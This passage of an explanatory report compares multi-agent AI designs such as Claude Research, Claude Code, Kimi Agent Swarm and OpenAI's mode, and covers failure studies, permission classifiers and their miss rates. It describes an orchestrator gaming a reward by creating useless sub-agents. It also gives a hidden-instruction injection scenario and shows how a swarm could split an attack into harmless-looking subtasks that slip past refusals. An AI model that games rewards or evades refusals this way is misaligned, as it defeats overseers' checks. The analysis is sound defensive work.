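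Discussion can help against misinformation, depending on how far it has spread. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests debate and voting with misinformation at levels that rise in thirds. On a test of moral judgement, debate scored 81% at the one-third level and voting scored 88% to 89%. At the two-thirds level, debate scored 56% and voting 33% to 35%. This is plausible because a vote follows the majority, whether its information is good or bad, while a debate lets the minority persuade the other agents. On a test of complex factual questions, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

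### Discussion against a single agent

A company could also spend the whole budget on one agent. The study by Kim and colleagues, which found that teams helped with financial analysis and hurt performance in Minecraft, included teams that debated in rounds and then voted. These agents were closer to real products than those in the voting experiments because they used stronger models and had tools. Across all six tests, the debating teams succeeded 47.7% of the time and single agents 46.6%, but the teams needed about 26 turns per task and the single agents about 7.

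Debate helped most on financial analysis, where it raised the success rate from 34.9% to 60.9%, nearly as much as an orchestrator with sub-agents did. On a web research test, debate raised the rate from 31.8% to 34.7%, while an orchestrator made almost no difference. On software repair, debate lowered the rate from 52.2% to 49.4%, but each software result comes from only 20 tasks, so the difference could easily be chance.

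The study doesn't compare debate with voting. When agents worked separately, the system joined their outputs without comparing them or counting votes, so their score of only 37% isn't evidence against voting. A company can't use this study to decide whether its own agents should debate or vote, and the studies that do compare the two mostly use small models on exam questions.

Mixing different models did not help much either. In 13 trial combinations on the web research test, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher, but Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger member. So the variety that theory recommends can lower scores when it means adding a weaker model.

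With a fixed budget, adding agents leaves less for each one's reasoning, and a growing share of the work goes into messages. Performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then got worse, and debate among copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that about eight agents is best for web development, but it measures the number of tokens each agent uses, which doesn't show whether the website is good.

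Kim and colleagues call the 45% threshold, above which extra agents tended to hurt performance, their most robust result, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that. The threshold comes from a term in their model that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents. They downgraded that term to a "directional pattern" after accounting for the fact that all their data came from just six tests. The simpler link between how well one agent does on a task and how well any design does on it held up after this adjustment, as one would expect. Two of the tests provide better support for the 45% rule, which matched the outcome in 94% of 16 combinations of model and test.

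### How discussions fail

A developer can't tell from a final score what to fix. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of open-source multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. Some come from the system's design, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Others arise between agents, when one ignores or withholds information another needs. The rest are checking failures, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result. The paper's collection of run records has grown to 1,642, and the systems in it failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

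The share of each kind of failure varies with the version of the study and the systems in it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a breakdown of about 42% for design and 37% for problems between agents, which leaves about a fifth for checking. It also reports that better prompts alone were often not enough to fix the failures, and that deeper changes to the systems were needed.

The list is out of date in some ways. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell into types that are not among the 14. Some of that gap reflects a wider definition of failure, which includes problems with building and maintaining the software as well as running it. The paper also acknowledges that the older list makes finer distinctions among failures between agents. *MAADBench* (2026) adds two categories, for mistakes that one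 agent makes by itself and for failures that result from earlier ones. In its tests, faulty reasoning and the errors that spread from it were the most common problems.

Some of the original kinds of error remain common in newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult a stronger model, found that the main errors were ignoring another agent's input and checking results wrongly. On a programming test, agents that were forced to consult at set points ignored the advice in many cases. A second opinion can therefore add to a product's running costs without any benefit, because the agent that asked for it carries on as before.

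Agents can also go wrong by deferring too much to each other. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions in fields such as medicine, coding and finance. Most of the failures came from how the groups reached agreement and from their failure to recover from errors, and fewer came from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many began just after the agents first saw each other's answers. In one forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from other agents led the group to drop a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents gave a confident forecast because no later agent checked whether the first had found any real evidence.

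Pitre and colleagues recommend that systems preserve minority views and verify the evidence before they finalise an answer. Both are easier if the developer has the full record of the discussion, but that record may not be enough to find the cause of a failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tests automated ways of tracing a failure to its source. In one setting, its own method identified the responsible agent 52% to 69% of the time, but the step where things went wrong only 23% to 38% of the time.

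## Claude Research and Claude Code: a lead agent that delegates

In Claude Research, a lead agent divides the work among sub-agents that don't talk to each other. They therefore can't talk each other out of a correct view, but the lead agent has to rely on their short reports about pages it hasn't read.

Anthropic described Claude Research in an engineering post in June 2025, and the post's figures date from that time. Claude Code also delegates to sub-agents and has changed a great deal since then.

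### How Claude Research answers a question

Suppose the homeowner asks Claude Research to compare five heat pumps. The lead agent first plans its approach and decides how many sub-agents it needs. It saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens and could otherwise drop the plan partway through the task.

The lead then creates the sub-agents. Anthropic found that each one needs an objective, a format for its report, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. A sub-agent searches, judges what it has found and adjusts its next search. Anthropic prompts it to start with short, broad queries, because agents tend to write long, specific queries that return few results.

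When the reports arrive, the lead combines them and decides whether it has enough information. If it doesn't, it can change its plan or create more sub-agents. Once it has enough, it passes the findings to a citation agent, which searches the documents for passages that support the report's claims. The homeowner receives the report with citations.

### What Anthropic measured in 2025

On Anthropic's own research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic did not publish either score. If the improvement is relative and the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%, which left plenty of room to improve.

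One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the job among sub-agents, which found the right names, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. The task suits delegation especially well because each company's board can be looked up separately.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from having several agents, because Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. Upgrading to Sonnet 4 was more effective than doubling the token budget of the older Sonnet 3.7. A company may therefore gain more from spending on a better model than on more agents.

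Early versions wasted much of their effort. Besides creating too many sub-agents, they searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, carried on after they had found enough, and distracted each other with updates. Anthropic responded by adding rules of thumb to the lead's prompt:

- For a simple fact, use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.
- For a direct comparison, use 2 to 4 sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each.
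- For complex research, use more than 10 sub-agents with clearly divided tasks.

Under these rules, the heat-pump comparison would get at most four sub-agents and about 60 tool calls, and at least one sub-agent would have to cover two pumps.

People who tried the system also found a problem that the automated tests had missed. The agents chose content farms, which write pages to rank highly in search engines, over better sources such as academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic reduced the problem by adding advice on source quality to the prompts.

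### How a guess becomes a fact

A lead agent has to rely on summaries if the material is too long for it to read. If five sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens, the total of 250,000 won't fit in the lead's context window, but five reports of 1,000 tokens fit easily. Anthropic calls compression the essence of search, but a summary can leave out qualifiers the lead needs to judge how far to trust a figure.

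Suppose the homeowner's house needs 6 kW of heat when it is −10°C outside. A sub-agent finds a retailer's page about an 8 kW pump. The manufacturer has published no figure for the pump's output at that temperature, so the retailer estimates from a smaller model that it should keep about 80%. The lead agent asked for one line on output in cold weather, so the sub-agent reports "6.4 kW at −10°C" and names the page.

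The lead puts 6.4 kW in a table next to four figures that manufacturers measured. The pump is the cheapest of those that reach 6 kW, so the lead recommends it. The citation agent finds the 80% figure on the retailer's page and adds a link. The final report then states as fact, with a citation, that the pump delivers 6.4 kW at −10°C. If the pump keeps only 70% of its output, it delivers 5.6 kW, and the house gets cold in the weather the homeowner was worried about.

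None of the agents made anything up. The estimate looked just like the measurements, so the lead agent had no reason to follow up on it. The citation agent could have caught the caveat, but Anthropic describes its job as locating sources for claims, and the page does contain the figure. The link may make the homeowner trust the figure more, though anyone who opens it can still find the caveat.

Anthropic used a model to grade test answers on whether the cited sources matched the claims. These grades can show developers that the system often drops caveats, but they don't correct the report the homeowner is reading.

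Longer chains of agents lose more information. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has a 73% chance of surviving three summaries.

Anthropic suggests that sub-agents save their full work in files and send the lead references to them, to avoid what it calls a "game of telephone". This works well for code and tables, which the lead can pass on without rewriting. With research notes, the lead still needs a reason to open a file, and if it opened them all, it would again be reading 250,000 tokens. Requiring sub-agents to quote the exact sentence behind every important number, and to note whether the number was measured, would use fewer tokens. In the heat-pump example, this would add perhaps fifty tokens to the report and show the lead that the figure was an estimate.

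### Three ways to delegate in Claude Code

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, so a badly described task can lead it to destroy work as well as produce a wrong answer. In 2025, Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for several agents because it has fewer tasks that can be done in parallel than research does. By November 2026, Claude Code offered three main ways to use several agents in one session. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation, except for the limits on workflows, which come from *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, an unofficial guide.

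| | Sub-agents | Agent teams | Dynamic workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates | Claude, as it goes along | A lead agent, usually with a shared task list | A script that Claude writes in advance |
| Where results go | To the agent that created the sub-agent | To the lead, and to any teammate | To the script, which returns a final answer |
| Default limits | 20 at once, three layers deep, no limit on the total | No fixed number | 16 at once, 1,000 per run |
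| Availability | On | Experimental, off by default | On for most paid plans |

A sub-agent normally starts without the user's conversation and works from a task description that Claude writes, though a fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Sub-agents get most of the main agent's tools, but Anthropic withholds the one for asking the user a question, so if Claude's description leaves something out, the sub-agent has to guess or report that it couldn't finish. Users can restrict a sub-agent's tools further. The built-in Explore sub-agent can search code but has no tools for editing it.

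Claude Code's users can see far more than Grok's customers can. A panel shows the running sub-agents as a tree, and the user can open any of their transcripts, send a message to correct one, or stop it. Claude Code keeps the transcripts on the user's computer, for 30 days by default. If a sub-agent had dropped the caveat about the heat pump, the user could find the retailer's page in its transcript. But sub-agents usually run in the background while the user does something else, and few people will read twenty transcripts.

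The lead agent in Claude Code can also send sub-agents corrections while they work, whereas the lead in the 2025 version of Claude Research couldn't steer them once they had started.

In an agent team, each teammate is a full Claude Code session that can claim tasks and message the others. Anthropic recommends teams for hard bugs, with each agent defending one explanation and challenging the others. It argues that the explanation that survives is much more likely to be right, but gives no measurements to support this. The experiments on debate are a reason for caution, although coding agents can settle many disputes by running the code, which agents answering exam questions usually can't do.

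Teams can be hard to control. Once a user turns the feature on, any sub-agent that Claude names normally becomes a teammate, so a team can form without anyone asking for it. Teammates generally start with the lead's permissions, and if the lead skips permission checks, so do they. A user can ask teammates to plan before they change anything, but Claude Code approves each plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. Teammates also work on the same copy of the files, so Anthropic advises giving each one different files to edit.

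Dynamic workflows move the coordination into code. Claude writes a script that might start one agent for each of 500 files, collect the results and send them to other agents to check. The results stay in the script, and Claude receives only the final answer. This keeps its context window almost empty, but Claude sees even less of the evidence than a lead agent that reads reports from five sub-agents.

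However, a workflow can use the extra agents to check the evidence. The built-in /deep-research workflow searches from several angles, compares sources, and removes claims that fail the checks. If a rate limit or an error prevents a check, the report lists the claim as unverified. An agent that went back to the retailer's page would have a good chance of noticing that the heat-pump figure was an estimate.

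Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* explains that the user has to confirm the first workflow. Before approving one, a user can read the script or just a list of its phases. During the run, the user can open each agent's prompt, recent tool calls and result, see how many tokens the agent has used, and stop it. Claude Code warns about runs with more than 25 agents or a projected 1.5 million tokens, but it doesn't pause them. A setting called ultracode, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, turns this warning off.

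### Who approves a sub-agent's actions

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve most commands and edits. When a background sub-agent needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it applies to every agent, including the main one. Agents can't approve each other's requests or pass on an approval that the user never gave.

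Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported its launch on 24 March. Anthropic made it the default on individual and Team plans in August, and later versions of Claude Code use it by default in terminal sessions on all plans.

Suppose Claude asks a sub-agent to clear out old test data. Anthropic says the classifier checks this work at three points. Before the sub-agent starts, the classifier reads the task description and can block the task if it looks dangerous. While the sub-agent works, it can usually read files and edit the project folder freely, but a command to delete cloud storage goes to the classifier. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report before Claude reads the report.

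If the classifier flags the report, Claude still receives it, with a security warning at the top. Withholding the report would waste hours of work if the alarm were false, and Claude may need it to repair any damage. But the warning only helps if Claude acts on it. Any action the report prompts Claude to take still has to pass the usual checks.

Requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier include the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agents' actions, other than simple lookups. They leave out what the agents found in files and web pages, so text on a hostile page can't reach the classifier directly. This also means the classifier can't check a report against its sources. It would have no grounds to flag the heat-pump report, because reading a retailer's page and misreporting it isn't a dangerous action.

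The classifier can also lose a user's instructions when Claude Code summarises a conversation. It finds an instruction such as "don't deploy until I've looked" by rereading the conversation before each decision. In a long session, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary to save space, and the instruction can disappear. For anything that must not happen, Anthropic advises users to set a deny rule, which Claude Code stores separately from the conversation.

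### How often the classifier is wrong

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 people to do a programming task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Real programmers may catch more, because they have more to lose than the testers, who weren't working on their own code. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous ones they approve.

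Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so its miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result.

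Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests auto mode is safer, but users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

None of these results is specific to sub-agents. Anthropic gives no error rate for the check on task descriptions or the check on final reports. The 89% can't be used to estimate either rate, because a command that deletes a database is easier to recognise than a vague task description that will later lead to that command. The check on individual actions might still catch the deletion.

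### When one agent is enough

In 2025, Anthropic argued that once models are intelligent enough, multi-agent systems become a vital way to improve performance. It compared them to human societies, which have achieved far more through cooperation than any person could alone.

In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic advises more restraint in delegating. It recommends staying in the main conversation when a task needs frequent discussion with the user, its stages share a lot of context, the change is small, or speed matters. A sub-agent makes sense for work that would produce a lot of text the main agent doesn't need, that should be done with fewer tools, or that can be finished independently and returned as a summary. Anthropic considers a team less effective than a single session or sub-agents when tasks depend on each other or involve the same file.

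A developer can use these criteria to merge unneeded sub-agents into one agent. Suppose one sub-agent plans a change, another writes it and a third tests it, and each has to read the same 30,000 tokens of code. A single agent would read the code only once, and it would remember why it chose the plan. If the tests produce 100,000 tokens of logs, it is still worth having a separate sub-agent run them and report only the failures.

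Some developers reached similar conclusions independently. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer describes repeatedly thinking that a company's agent needed sub-agents, but each time finding an alternative that felt more natural. The engineer eventually added them, partly because the problem seemed interesting, and later found a use for them in workflows controlled by code.

The newer advice is closer to the older post than it seems. Anthropic warned in 2025 against using several agents for tasks with shared context or many dependencies, and the search for board members easily meets the 2026 criteria. However, better models may have reduced the advantage of using several agents. If extra agents help least where a single agent already does well, as Kim and colleagues found, each new model should leave fewer tasks worth dividing.

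But Anthropic has also been making it easier to use many agents. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* argues that Claude Opus 4.8 is intelligent enough to write a workflow tailored to each task, and ultracode lets it do so without the user asking. There is a good argument for having some agents check others' work, since a single agent may overlook its own mistakes. The argument for a planner that only passes instructions to a coder is much weaker. Anthropic suggests trying a workflow on one folder before running it on a whole project, which would also let a developer compare it with a single agent at modest cost.

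If the homeowner reads the comparison of five heat pumps and then asks whether the quietest one would work with small radiators, the lead agent should probably answer the question itself, because it already has the information about the radiators and a new sub-agent would have only what the lead included in its instructions.

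## Kimi Agent Swarm: a model trained to create sub-agents

When its lead agent created too many sub-agents, Anthropic added rules of thumb to the agent's prompt. Moonshot instead trained a model to decide when sub-agents help. Its product, Kimi Agent Swarm, has no fixed roles or workflow, so Moonshot does not decide in advance how it divides a task.

Moonshot described the training in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, February 2026). Of the companies whose commercial products appear in Zhang's survey, which runs to May 2026, only Moonshot had disclosed that it trains an orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

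### From 100 sub-agents to 300

The orchestrator has two special tools. One creates a sub-agent, with a name and a system prompt that the orchestrator writes. The other sends that sub-agent a task, and the orchestrator can start many tasks at once. Each sub-agent works alone and returns a single message. For the heat-pump question, the orchestrator might create one researcher for each pump, or one for noise and one for running costs, or it might do everything itself. In Moonshot's tests, only the orchestrator seems to have had these two tools, so there would have been only one layer of sub-agents.

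The first version, released in January 2026, could run up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls on a task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. In April, with the K2.6 model, Moonshot raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 tool calls. At those limits, each sub-agent makes about 13 calls on average, down from 15. Moonshot's own pages give the 4,000 figure for the whole task, but The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* gives 4,000 steps for each sub-agent, which would make 1.2 million in total.

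The limits were the same in August, when Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* named Kimi K3 as the model behind the swarm and listed four paid plans that include it. Moonshot has since announced a newer model, K3.1 Pro (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but it isn't clear whether the swarm now uses it.

### Training only the orchestrator

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Moonshot has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the average.

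When several agents produce one result, it is hard to tell which of them deserve credit for it, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose five sub-agents each research a heat pump, one misreads a noise figure, and the final recommendation is wrong. If training adjusted every agent according to the final result, it would discourage the four that did their jobs correctly. If the recommendation happened to be right anyway, training would reward the mistake.

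Moonshot avoids part of this problem by freezing the sub-agents. They run on an earlier saved version of the model, and their weights don't change while the orchestrator learns. The training treats a sub-agent's report much like a web page, as information the orchestrator has to deal with. An orchestrator that often receives wrong noise figures can learn to write clearer instructions or ask a second sub-agent. Freezing also makes training more stable, because the orchestrator isn't learning to manage agents that keep changing. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and moved to larger ones later.

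The drawback is that the sub-agents learn nothing from working in a team. If they tend to leave caveats out of their reports, this training won't correct the habit, although the orchestrator may learn to ask for caveats.

Freezing also doesn't show which of the orchestrator's decisions mattered. If it creates a sub-agent and the task succeeds, the task might have succeeded anyway. Zhang points out that the run contains no evidence about this, because nobody ran the alternative from the same point. Comparing several attempts at one problem helps, but the attempts usually differ in many ways besides that decision.

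### What the reward pays for

Moonshot scores each attempt with this formula:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how good the final result is. The other two are temporary bonuses, and Moonshot reduces their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training.

The first bonus, r_parallel, rewards the creation of sub-agents. Without it, the orchestrator may do everything itself in sequence, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. A model that already works fairly well alone will probably do worse the first few times it uses sub-agents, so it may stop creating them before it learns to use them.

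But a bonus for creating sub-agents can lead the orchestrator to create useless ones just to earn it, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second bonus, r_finish, counters this by rewarding completed sub-tasks.

The table uses invented numbers for three attempts at the heat-pump comparison to show how the terms interact. Each bonus has a weight of 0.4 when it applies.

| Attempt | Quality | Parallel | Finish | Score with parallel bonus only | Score with both bonuses | Score with neither |
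|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Five sub-agents, one per pump | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | **1.25** | 0.65 |
| Fifty sub-agents with vague tasks | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2 | **0.90** | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The fifty useless sub-agents score highest when only the parallel bonus applies, and the sensible division scores highest when both bonuses apply. Once the bonuses are gone, the single agent scores highest, because in this example the team never produced the better comparison. By then the orchestrator has practiced using teams, and it should keep using them only where they improve the result.

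A model could earn the second bonus by creating fifty trivial sub-tasks, since all of them would finish. Phasing out the bonus limits this problem, but Moonshot hasn't published the formulas for either bonus, their starting weights or the schedule for removing them, so outsiders can't check how well the balance works or repeat the training.

Moonshot also chose training tasks that favour teams of agents. Some require information from many independent sources, and others require several lines of reasoning that are combined at the end. A single agent would struggle to finish them within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel.

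### Critical steps

Moonshot limits how long an attempt may take, but it doesn't count every agent's steps. It counts *critical steps*, which are the steps on the longest path through the run. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of sub-agents. The formula adds up the orchestrator's steps and, for each group, the steps of its slowest member:

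critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest sub-agent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator takes 5 steps, one of which starts four sub-agents in parallel. They take 10, 12, 8 and 20 steps. The run has 5 + 20 = 25 critical steps. The same work done in sequence would take 5 + 10 + 12 + 8 + 20 = 55 steps.

The measure encourages an even division of work. If the orchestrator splits the 20-step job into two jobs of 10 steps, the slowest sub-agent takes 12 steps and the total falls to 17. If it keeps the four original jobs but runs them in two groups, first those of 10 and 12 steps and then those of 8 and 20, the total rises to 5 + 12 + 20 = 37.

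Critical steps don't measure cost. If the orchestrator adds ten pointless sub-agents that take 6 steps each, the run still has 25 critical steps, but the total across all agents rises from 55 steps to 115. The customer would pay for the extra work, and the limit on critical steps wouldn't prevent it. Moonshot also describes a reward for using fewer tokens, but doesn't say whether it counts sub-agents' tokens.

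### What Moonshot measured

The technical report compares the K2.5 swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (obscure facts on the web) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (broad collection of information) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test (mass downloads, long documents and similar tasks) | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The gain on BrowseComp looks large mainly because Moonshot counted a question as a failure when the single agent ran out of room in its context window. In another run, the single agent could delete its history whenever it grew too long and carry on, and it scored 74.9%. This crude way of managing memory gained 14.3 of the 17.8 points, so the swarm added only 3.5. The swarm's score and the 74.9% both seem to come from single runs, so part of the 3.5-point difference could be chance.

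K2.6 may have had a similar gap. Verdent reports 86.3% on BrowseComp for that model's swarm, and The Decoder reports 83.2% for the model. If the lower figure is for a single agent that can clear its history, the swarm's advantage was about 3 points. Moonshot's help pages show a much larger gap, with 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm. These figures don't match the technical report, and Moonshot doesn't explain why.

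The WideSearch result is more impressive. The F1 score, which Moonshot averaged over four runs, combines the share of required items the system found with the share of its answers that were right. The swarm also beat a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent, which scored 76.2%. The third test had the highest relative gain, but Moonshot wrote it to reward dividing the work and hasn't made it public.

The advertised speed-up of 4.5 times also comes from WideSearch. The swarm needed about a third of the single agent's time to reach an F1 score of 30%, and less than a quarter to reach 70%. The help page for the K3 version gives 4.5 times as the general speed-up, although that is the highest that Moonshot measured on one test with an older model.

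Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens the swarm used in total. On BrowseComp, each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps, so fifty of them could take 5,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computing power, as it probably did in Anthropic's tests. Moonshot also doesn't compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that has the same tools and a good prompt. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose, which suggests that the orchestrator was learning something useful but doesn't show how much of the final gain a prompt could have achieved.

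### Predicting what the swarm will do

Agent Swarm's orchestrator decides how to divide the work at run time, so a developer can't read the plan beforehand, as they could with a workflow they wrote themselves. The orchestrator chooses the number of sub-agents and writes their roles. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* gives examples such as "physics researcher" and "fact-checker". A small change to the request might produce a different set of sub-agents.

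Developers have to test with samples. A developer could run the heat-pump question fifty times and record how many sub-agents the orchestrator created, what instructions it gave them and how much each run cost. It would also help to measure the share of sub-agents' actions that are relevant to the task, as Zhang proposes. But fifty successful runs on heat pumps are little evidence of how the orchestrator would handle a request to sort through a company's contracts.

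Moonshot has described training with up to 100 sub-agents, but the product now runs up to 300. An orchestrator that divides work well among 100 may create duplicates or overlook reports with 300. Moonshot may have retrained it for larger teams, but Zhang found no public account of this and considers the effect of team size under-studied.

Verdent raises a related problem for businesses, which can't inspect or adjust how K2.6 decides when to step in and reassign a stalled sub-agent's work. A developer who coordinates agents in ordinary code can set a time limit and a maximum number of retries.

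Programmers keep some control even when a model is trained to create sub-agents. The orchestrator can only request a sub-agent, and ordinary software has to start it. That software could refuse any request after the 20th, for example, or get the user's approval first. Developers who run Kimi on their own machines could add such a rule, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its main models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised K3's weights by 27 July.

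Written instructions also still affect the structure. In one of Moonshot's examples, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video game recordings in 32 files. The orchestrator cited a file of standing instructions to use parallel sub-agents for large videos. It created 32, one for each video file, and later nine more to cut clips. Anyone who had read the instructions could have predicted the first 32, but probably not the other nine.

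### Speed and oversight

The limit on critical steps encourages speed even though Moonshot gives no bonus for it, because an orchestrator that runs out of steps can't finish. The limit also affects how the orchestrator can check its work. In the example with 25 critical steps, a second sub-agent researching the same pump in parallel adds no critical steps if it takes no more than 20 steps. A checker that needs 6 steps after the reports arrive raises the total to at least 31. A later check is often better because the checker can examine the first sub-agent's claims. The orchestrator will learn to make such checks only if they improve the final result enough to justify the extra steps.

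None of the three reward terms explicitly covers oversight. An orchestrator gets no extra reward for making a plan that a person can follow, using a small team, or stopping to ask before it does something expensive. Oversight could still affect r_perf, since Moonshot uses models to grade some tasks on qualities such as following instructions strictly. But a grader that looks mainly at the finished comparison is unlikely to score whether a person could have followed the work.

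This doesn't show that the swarm is harder to oversee than other products, since other companies may not train for oversight either. Zhang found no method that rewards agents for letting a person steer them partway through a run, and none that trains the orchestrator to decide when to stop. Rewarding oversight directly could also backfire. A limit in the software would be harder to game than a reward, which might teach a model to write reassuring plans that don't match what its sub-agents do.

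According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, users can see the orchestrator's reasoning, the websites that agents visit, and each sub-agent's progress and results while the task runs. A homeowner could find the page a doubtful noise figure came from, which Grok's customers often can't do. But reviewing 4,000 tool calls at ten seconds each would take about 11 hours.

Programmers may get a more useful record. *Runtime · SubagentBatch & disk*, part of an unofficial course on Moonshot's programming tool Kimi Code, describes a separate log for every agent and a list of which agent created which. A developer could search these files for an error instead of watching for it.

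### Are the sub-agents isolated from each other?

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run code and open files without affecting anything outside it. If every sub-agent has its own sandbox, a sub-agent that goes wrong can damage only its own work. In May 2026, Zhang found no public explanation of how Kimi isolates each sub-agent, and listed this as an open problem for systems that create agents during a run.

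Moonshot's K2.5 technical report states that every agent task receives an environment with a sandbox during training. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the later K3 report, adds that Moonshot has published the code of the sandbox platform it used for training. The platform runs microVMs, small virtual machines that provide strong isolation because each has its own operating system.

Neither document makes clear two things a customer would need to know about the product: whether each sub-agent gets its own microVM or all 300 share one, and whether they share files, passwords or logged-in accounts. In the video example, all 32 sub-agents saved their work to one results folder, so they seem to have shared at least some storage.

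Suppose one of the five sub-agents researching heat pumps opens a page with a hidden instruction to change every other pump's noise figure. If that sub-agent can write only to its own folder, the attack spoils one report. If all five share a writable folder, the attack can spoil the whole comparison, and the orchestrator would see five reports that agree about which pump is quietest. Sandboxes wouldn't stop the affected sub-agent from making false claims in its own report, so the orchestrator would still need to check suspicious claims.

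The question now matters to more businesses. On 5 November 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi Hosted Agents, which runs long tasks and teams of agents on Moonshot's servers, as the Chinese news site 财经网 reported in *月之暗面：KimiHostedAgents正式发布* (2026). Customers don't have to build or maintain the software that runs the agents, but they must rely on Moonshot to keep those agents apart.

### Safety tests

The K2.5 technical report contains no safety tests of the swarm, and Moonshot's help pages and launch post about the product don't mention any. Moonshot has taken some precautions with the model itself. It deliberately limited its October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

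Every sub-agent that ran on this model would have the same limit. But if the limit depends on the model recognising a harmful request, a swarm might get round it by accident. An orchestrator could divide an attack into a search for a company's software, a list of known faults in that software and a short program to test one of them. Each sub-agent would receive only one task, which could look harmless. The orchestrator would receive the whole request, so safety would depend largely on whether it refuses.

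*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent study, tested K3 for honesty, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge, among other things. It compared two set-ups that differed in who hosted the model, whether it reasoned before answering and whether a filter was active. That comparison can't show whether a team of agents is more or less safe than one.

Moonshot could find out by giving the same harmful requests and hostile web pages to a single agent and to swarms of different sizes. It would also need to record whether the sub-agents completed harmful tasks that the orchestrator later left out of its answer, because if it checked only the answer, it would count those runs as safe.

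## OpenAI's multi-agent mode: what developers can see and limit

In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, a developer can see which agents took part in a run and much of what they did, but OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents. The developer can limit how many sub-agents work at the same time, but not how many the model creates in total.

The mode is a beta feature of the Responses API, an interface that lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's documentation of 22 November 2026, it is available with every GPT-5.6 model and with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Once a developer turns the mode on, the model decides whether to create sub-agents and what to ask them. The sub-agents run on the same model as the root agent.

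### One code review

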